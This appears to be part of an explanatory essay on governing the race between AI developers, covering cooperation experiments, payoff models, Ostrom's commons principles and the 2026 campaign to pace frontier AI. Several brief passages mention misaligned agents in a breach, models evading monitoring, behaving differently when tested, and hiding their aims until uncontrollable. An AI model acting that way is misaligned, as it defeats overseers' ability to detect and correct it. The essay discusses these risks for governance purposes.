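The apple and coin games involved only artificial agents. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned rule on people. Groups of four shared a pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager gave the players units from the pool, and they chose how many to keep or return. Returned units grew by 40 percent. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the manager and maximise what the players kept over the whole game, then compared it with three simple rules, using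 40 groups for each.

| How the manager divided the pool | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still receiving units |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% |
| Half equally, half by what players had returned | 30% | 30% |
| Entirely by what players had returned | 60% | 0% |
| Learned rule | 65% | 36% |

Dividing the pool equally rewarded free-riders. Dividing it according to past returns shut out anyone who gave nothing back even once, since a player who receives no units can't return any. The learned rule typically cut off such players for one to five rounds, then gave them a generous share to bring them back. Players kept about two and a half times as much in total under this rule as under the best simple rule.

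Koster and colleagues then wrote a rule that people could understand. It divided the pool equally when it was full and mostly by how much each player had returned in the past when it wasn't. With 190 units left, it divided about a third of them equally, and with 180 only a tenth. In the final comparison, players earned somewhat more under an improved neural network, but they judged the simple rule fairer and preferred to play under it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the same question in networks, where each participant is also a local pool and a planner can influence the others only through what it allocates.

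*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the main methods on six language models. The models played four social dilemmas and were told to maximise their own points. On the scale below, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 100 is the result if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single game with no help | 7 |
| New partners each round, with detailed records of past play | 23 |
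| New partners each round, with simple records | 32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that players may let choose for them | 70 |
| A binding contract | 80 |

Repetition, mediators and contracts all scored about 99 or 100 in a simulation where users gradually switched to the models that earned most. Reputation was disappointing. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

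### What does the developer race supply?

| Method | What it needs | Does the race supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to inequality | Someone who can change most players' motives | Hardly, though sharing the prize has a similar effect |
| Retaliation and forgiveness | Later rounds, visible actions and a penalty that hits the cheat | Partly |
| Punishment and reputation | Honest records and punishers who come out ahead | Partly |
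| Contracts | Detectable breaches and an enforcer | Sometimes within a country, rarely between rival powers |
| A rule for sharing the resource | A manager who controls it | Rarely |

No designer can make a company feel guilt, and a founder who feels it may still answer to investors who don't. A developer with a conscience would also be like the lone guilty agent that cleans while others pick. Sharing the prize is more practical because it changes the payoff from winning and doesn't require developers to care about different things.

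Retaliation is more practical, because companies release new models several times a year and their rivals can see the releases, though not the tests that were skipped. OpenAI's provision for relaxing its safeguards after a competitor does so is a form of conditional cooperation. In the coin game, retaliation hurts only the two players, but a developer that responds to a rival's carelessness by becoming careless itself also endangers the public and every careful rival. Withholding something the careless developer wants, such as the threat reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum share, would be a more targeted penalty, although a mild one.

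If Amodei is right, a reputation for safety already helps AI companies recruit. But the agents in Dasgupta and Musolesi's study had complete and honest records, while outsiders know little about what happens inside an AI company. The study's result also suggests asking who would gain by exposing a developer that cuts corners. Employees who do so may lose their careers, so rewarding accurate reports might do more than appealing to conscience.

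Contracts gave the best results with language models, and they are the hardest method to arrange between countries. Courts can enforce an agreement between two American companies if antitrust law allows it, but no court can collect from a government that refuses to pay. The method also requires one party to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is unrealistic because the American and Chinese governments would both want to write the terms.

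A manager like Koster's would need to control something developers can't do without. If a government rationed computing power, it could briefly cut off a company that skipped a safety test, then restore its share. Today developers buy their own chips, so such a rule would fit a publicly funded computing centre better than the leading companies.

The beam in the apple game is roughly like the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between states, since both remove a rival for a time. But agents hit by the beam always came back after 25 steps, and using it could not start a war.

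### What if there is no next round?

Retaliation deters a developer from defecting only if it has enough to lose later. The prisoner's dilemma shown earlier pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 4 to a lone defector. Suppose two developers play it repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight each developer gives to a payoff one round away. Here it reflects both patience and the chance of a next round.

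- Always cooperating is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now is worth 4 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the discount factor δ is 1/3 or more. In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting alone instead of cooperating (4 − 3), divided by the difference between the payoffs for defecting alone and for mutual defection (4 − 1). When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 13. With the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues used, the threshold is 1/2, and they set the chance of another round at 0.8. The selfish customers in the energy experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues faced the same kind of condition, and sustained the reserve only when they gave enough weight to the future.

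When a race is nearly over, a company's discount factor can fall below the threshold. Suppose a company gives next year's payoff 90 percent of the weight of this year's, but thinks the race has only a 35 percent chance of still being open. Its discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.35, or about 0.32, and it defects. If everyone knows which round will be the last, cooperation can unravel. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody can lose anything by defecting in the one before, and so on back to the start. Experimenters therefore usually hide which round is the last or let chance decide it.

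AI adds a worse problem, because defecting may itself end the race. Suppose a developer that takes a shortcut while its rival is careful has some chance of winning permanently, after which it gets 10 in every later round. If it doesn't win, the rival retaliates for good and both get 1 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the choice looks like this:

| Chance that the shortcut wins the race | Value of cooperating | Value of the shortcut |
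|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 13 |
| 10% | 30 | 21.1 |
| 20% | 30 | 29.2 |
| 30% | 30 | 37.3 |

Cooperation fails once the chance of winning exceeds 21 percent, because a developer that has won has no retaliation to fear. More patience would have saved the energy reserve, but it barely helps here. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 moves the limit only to 22 percent, because a patient developer also values a permanent victory more.

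The possibility of disaster can make a developer cooperate, but through fear of the catastrophe rather than fear of retaliation. Suppose the shortcut has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs the developer 100 and ends the game. The shortcut is then worth 26.4, and the developer cooperates. A developer that put the risk at 1 percent would still value the shortcut at 36.2 and take it. Many developers that expected their rival to cause the catastrophe anyway would also take it, as in Tan's model. The risk also makes the threat to retaliate harder to believe, since carrying it out would mean taking the same risk.

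Two changes would restore cooperation in the 30 percent case without relying on fear. If inspectors caught half of all winning shortcuts in time to undo them, the chance of winning would fall to 15 percent and the shortcut would be worth about 25. If a prior agreement forced the winner to share, leaving it with 6 a round instead of 10, the shortcut would be worth 26.5. Both changes require someone who can overrule a developer that is about to win or has already won.

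The race may not have such a final round. As Askell and colleagues pointed out, companies may go on competing to stay ahead. In that case the ordinary threshold of 1/3 applies, and retaliation could work for a long time. But developers must act on their beliefs about when the race will end, and many talk as though the end were close.

### Rehearsing rules before anyone relies on them

These games may be more useful for testing rules than for designing developers' behaviour. Before trying their learned rule on people, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in hundreds of earlier games. Simulations with these virtual players closely predicted how real groups would fare, even under rules absent from the training data. The researchers could therefore discard bad rules in simulation and test only the promising ones on paid volunteers.

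Nobody could build virtual AI companies in the same way, because there are no records of hundreds of past AI races to imitate. Researchers could instead start by having volunteers play Fernández Domingos and Han's race game with inspections or a shared prize added, to test whether either makes people more careful. Koster's volunteers came only from Britain and the United States and played for small sums, so even a clear result from a similar experiment would be weak evidence about how a company with billions at stake would behave.

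A simulation can be less realistic if it is used only to look for loopholes. Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed the behaviour of their forgiving agent and trained a selfish newcomer against it to see whether the newcomer could learn to cheat. The newcomer learned to cooperate, whereas newcomers trained against an agent that always cooperated learned to exploit it. A regulator could test a draft safety rule the same way, by training agents to make as much profit as they can while technically complying. If the agents found a loophole, the regulator could fix the rule before a company discovered it. Finding none would prove little, because real companies have lawyers, lobbyists and many options that the simulation leaves out.

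## Can developers govern their race the way communities govern a commons?

Farmers, herders and fishing villages have often had to make their own rules for sharing a resource, and some of those rules have lasted for centuries. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom compared long-lived arrangements with ones that had failed, and listed eight "design principles" that the long-lived ones shared. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss limits on their own race, so we can check how many of the eight principles they meet.

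### Sharing a river in Valencia

One of Ostrom's cases is the plain around Valencia, in Spain, where thousands of small farms draw water from the Turia river. In 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to agree on rules. When water is short, farmers take turns in a fixed order. Each uses what the crop needs, without waste, and then the next farmer opens a gate. The farmer who is waiting has a good reason to watch the one before, so monitoring takes very little effort.

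| Ostrom's principle | In Valencia |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Only certain land carries a right to water |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | The rules tighten in a drought, and larger farms pay more for upkeep |
| 3. Users help make the rules | Farmers elect the officials who run their canal |
| 4. Monitors who answer to the users | Guards patrol the canals, and neighbours watch each other |
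| 5. Graduated sanctions | Fines are usually small and rise with the offence |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | A court of farmers sits outside the cathedral every Thursday and rules at once |
| 7. The right to organise | Spanish governments have long recognised the court |
| 8. Several layers of organisation | Each canal runs itself, and the canals deal jointly with the river |

Later research mostly supports the list. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good evidence for the principles, though they proposed splitting three of them into two parts each. In 2016 Baggio and colleagues compared 69 irrigation systems, fisheries and forests. The second principle mattered for success in all three settings, while the importance of others varied. Clear limits on who may take part mattered most where the resource moves around, as fish do. Both studies compared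 existing communities, so they can't show that adopting the eight principles somewhere new would work.

Ostrom also chose her cases from a limited range. Each resource was renewable and lay within one country, and between 50 and 15,000 people depended heavily on it. In the oldest cases, the same families had stayed for generations and expected their grandchildren to stay too. She deliberately left out cases in which the users could do major harm to outsiders or could form a cartel and raise prices.

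AI developers are few, know each other well and depend on the same technology, which should help them cooperate. But Ostrom's study of commons excluded nonrenewable resources and cases where users can seriously harm outsiders, and both exclusions apply to AI developers. They are using up a margin of safety, the time people have to find and fix dangers before more capable systems arrive. Most of the people who rely on that margin don't build AI, so an agreement could suit every developer and still leave everyone else facing too much risk.

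### The campaign to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

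On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that developers had to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group could take over much of the internet. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

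1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The other leading companies responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

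Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding".

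Two more proposals appeared on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI's ideas about what such limits should measure.

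### Who is inside the boundary?

The accord covers the six companies that signed it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is more general and counts any company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations as a frontier developer. This threshold is clear but may not stay useful, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks such gains account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

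Open-weight models make the boundary harder to defend, because anyone with enough computers can train them further. If open-weight models are only three to six months behind the best closed ones, a pause by the leaders that lasted longer than that would let outsiders catch up.

China is the largest gap in this kind of self-governance. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both sides are moving at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed, their lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone in a year.

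Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that this isn't nearly enough. He forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project and thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. He wants American developers to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious. If China refused a deal, he would have them resume as slowly as they could without losing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects that Congress or the White House may act regardless of what China does, because the American lead is large and the speed of progress will frighten politicians.

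Amodei would extend the lead by keeping advanced chips from China. In Ostrom's terms, export controls keep outsiders away from the resource. But the United States would have to make a deal with these same outsiders, and they may see the controls as evidence that it wants permanent superiority.

So developers only partly meet the first principle. An agreement among American companies could last as long as they stay ahead, which may be a year or two at most.

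### What should a limit measure?

A rule fits its resource if it restricts whatever causes the damage. Valencia's farmers can see how much water is in the canal, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss, which developers usually track, is the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which gave competitors a clearer view of its progress.

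In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed this and published Anthropic's figures in return. But loss depends only on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as its developer wants.

The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, Mowshowitz notes, so a limit would have missed nearly all the progress in that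 time.

Kaplan also objected that a company could alter its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He added that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

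These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a company can lower its score by testing less thoroughly. Loss is at least a single number that an outsider could check.

Leicht distinguishes three kinds of rule: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards developers must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. He thinks pacing would need all three, and input limits look easy to game to him. For example, a company could record computing power used for research as used for customer service.

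Amodei proposes a limit of the third kind. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland's group estimates how far each would delay two milestones if developers kept to it throughout:

| Waiting period | AI that can fully automate AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
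|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. By the same model, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. Even the longer wait would be much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

The leading companies now accept, at least in public, that there should be limits, and are arguing about which ones. Fearon expects this kind of bargaining before any deal, and the second principle isn't met until the bargaining ends.

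Under the third principle, the people who must follow the rules help make them. The companies do this by drafting most of the proposals, and their employees have had some influence through the July statement. The public bears much of the risk but has a say only through governments, which have so far left the details to the companies. OpenAI accepts that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but hasn't explained how society would make that decision.

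### Evaluators inside the companies

Monitoring has advanced further than any other part of the campaign. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

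Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious harm within the company before any customer used it. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model, and an evaluator who sees only the model can't judge those. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

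Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that this will restrain anyone. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it, and that the supervisors matter because banks can face large fines. Without such requirements and penalties, he expects evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

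Part of Karpf's argument concerns pay. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees beside them do to apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

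Anthropic's criteria address some of this. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates.

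Ostrom's evidence partly supports both sides. Many communities have policed themselves with little help from the state, so Karpf's general distrust of self-regulation goes too far. But a Valencian farmer who lets a neighbour steal water loses part of the crop, whereas a company that overlooks its own or a rival's carelessness leaves most of the danger with the public. AI monitors should therefore answer to the public as well as to developers, and METR's freedom to publish is a step towards that.

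Evaluators can also be useful without the power to punish. In a stag hunt, each company mainly needs to know that its rivals are keeping their word. Karpf's objection is strongest if the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

### What happens to a company that cheats?

Ostrom found that penalties in lasting commons tend to start small. If a farmer takes extra water in a desperate week, a modest fine is enough to stop it becoming a habit. The fine also shows other farmers that violations are being caught, which makes them more willing to follow the rules.

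The pacing campaign has almost nothing of this kind. The White House Accord relies on conscience. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. California's law comes closest to a graduated sanction, because it fines large developers more for more serious violations. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like Anthropic, which has told investors that it could be worth over $2 trillion.

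Amodei's proposed law would add a far heavier penalty: the government could block a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The proposal addresses much of Karpf's earlier complaint that monitors lack enforcement power. But it would also apply to Anthropic's rivals, and Karpf thinks Anthropic tends to favour rules that give it an advantage. Lifland supports the power to block but expects bitter arguments about its use because the science of measuring these risks is so poor.

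Longer waiting periods, which Amodei would let an agency impose, could provide some penalties between a small fine and a ban. Suppose a company skips a 60-day wait. If evaluators always notice, adding 60 days to its next wait cancels the gain. If they notice half the time, the extra wait has to be 120 days. An agency could start there and add more days for repeated offences. A fine large enough to matter would be harder to calculate, since nobody knows what a 60-day lead is worth.

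The sixth principle, a cheap and quick way to settle disputes, is also missing. OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed courteously over loss, but only in blog posts, and neither has to accept the other's view. If one company accused another of crossing a limit, only a court could give a binding answer. Lawsuits often take years, by which time the model in dispute would be obsolete.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

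Governments don't normally object when farmers agree to take less water, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back better products, because customers then get less for their money. A joint slowdown by AI developers could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety. This is the second situation that Ostrom left out of her study.

The Associated Press reported that on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI company). They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit may make company lawyers nervous about even discussing restraint.

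Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Altman welcomed the idea of federal standards but said that OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down voluntarily and said that otherwise he would regard their campaign as a bid to capture the regulators or an election stunt.

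Altman and Sacks are right that each company can legally be careful on its own. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But a company that acts alone has no assurance that others will follow, the problem the July statement described. Matching public pledges are a compromise, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal this way, with each company adopting the common limits individually. Such pledges may be legally safer than a signed agreement, though the September lawsuit challenges public statements too. They are weaker, because any company can withdraw its pledge.

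Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance could be enough to let developers share test results or agree on evaluators. A limit on the pace of progress restricts competition more directly, so a law imposing it on all developers would be legally safer than an agreement among them.

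The White House has given developers part of the right to organise. By endorsing the accord, it has encouraged them to set safety standards together, and Altman argues that discussing perplexity limits would serve that aim. But Basu sums up the administration's terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and relying on self-policing. Those terms include no promise to protect companies that agree to go slower.

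### From companies to countries

Ostrom's eighth principle is that resources too large for one group should be governed in several connected layers. AI governance has the beginnings of these layers, but they connect poorly. Within the United States, the main dispute is whether a federal law should stop states from making their own AI laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

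Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, The Next Web reported. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a safety group complained that it had no means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Shared alerts could still help, but the call adds little to what its signatories were already willing to do.

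Amodei suggests starting with the easiest agreements with China, such as a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses like making biological weapons. Both sides could then agree to test models before release, perhaps through an international body. The hardest agreement would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to fairly fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles without removing either side's deterrent. The United States and China took a smaller step in September, when the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

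### An intermediary that charges a fee

If no government can enforce a deal between rivals, a private body might try to make membership worth paying for. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that would find useful trades between developers, such as sharing computing power, data or research that doesn't compete directly. It would charge a fee for each trade and spend the money on alignment research. The proposal builds on Tan's model, in which developers deploy AGI even at an expected loss.

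Each trade makes both companies more capable, which speeds up the race. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the expected harm the trade adds. This is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they impose on others. If a trade raised the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000, the fee would be $10 billion.

Two companies that met through the intermediary might make their next trade without it. Kapelko proposes excluding companies that do this from later trades. Suppose each trade is worth 10 to a company, its share of the fee is 2, and it expects one trade a year. A company that avoids the fee gains 2 once but loses 8, the value of a trade minus the fee, in every later year. Paying the fee is better as long as δ, the discount factor used earlier, is above 0.2. This is an ordinary repeated game, so the threat of exclusion weakens if a company thinks the race is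 about to end.

Kapelko proves that the range in which developers race at an expected loss would eventually disappear, because the fees pay for research that makes AGI safer. The proof assumes that this research improves safety without also making AI more capable. If too much of it does both, every trade makes matters worse, so a busier intermediary does more damage. The proof also does not guarantee that the range disappears before someone deploys AGI.

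The size of the fee is another weakness. Kapelko assumes that it would be less than the cost of arranging a trade directly, but nothing ensures this when the fee has to cover a share of the cost of a catastrophe. If two companies could arrange the trade themselves for $1 billion, they would be strongly tempted to avoid a $10 billion fee. The members would also be competitors sharing computing power and research, so the intermediary would need the same legal protection as a joint slowdown.

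### No second season

A village that lets its boats catch too many fish has a bad season but can lower the limit for the next one. Many of the communities Ostrom studied arrived at their rules through repeated mistakes like this. But a catastrophe caused by AI might leave nobody able to revise the rules.

Developers can learn from smaller accidents. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it, and within three months developers had let evaluators in, signed two declarations and begun to publish figures they used to keep secret. But developers will learn the right lessons from small accidents only if a large one would have similar causes. If a model hid its aims until no one could stop it, its safety record would look encouraging until then.

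Developers may also have too little time between accidents to refine their rules, whereas Valencia's farmers had centuries. Leicht points out that passing a law can take longer than developing a new generation of models, and that a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports.

Fear of a catastrophe can lead a group to cooperate, but mainly when its members know where the danger begins. In a laboratory game that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012, groups usually avoided a simulated disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute to prevent it, but usually contributed too little when they knew only a range. AI developers face more uncertainty than those groups did, because they don't agree even on a range for where the danger begins.

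Ostrom's principle of mild penalties for first offences can work for AI developers when everyone would survive the first offence, such as a company filing a late report or skipping a few days of a waiting period. For a step that might be irreversible, such as letting AI build its successors without human supervision, evaluators would have to be able to stop a company beforehand.
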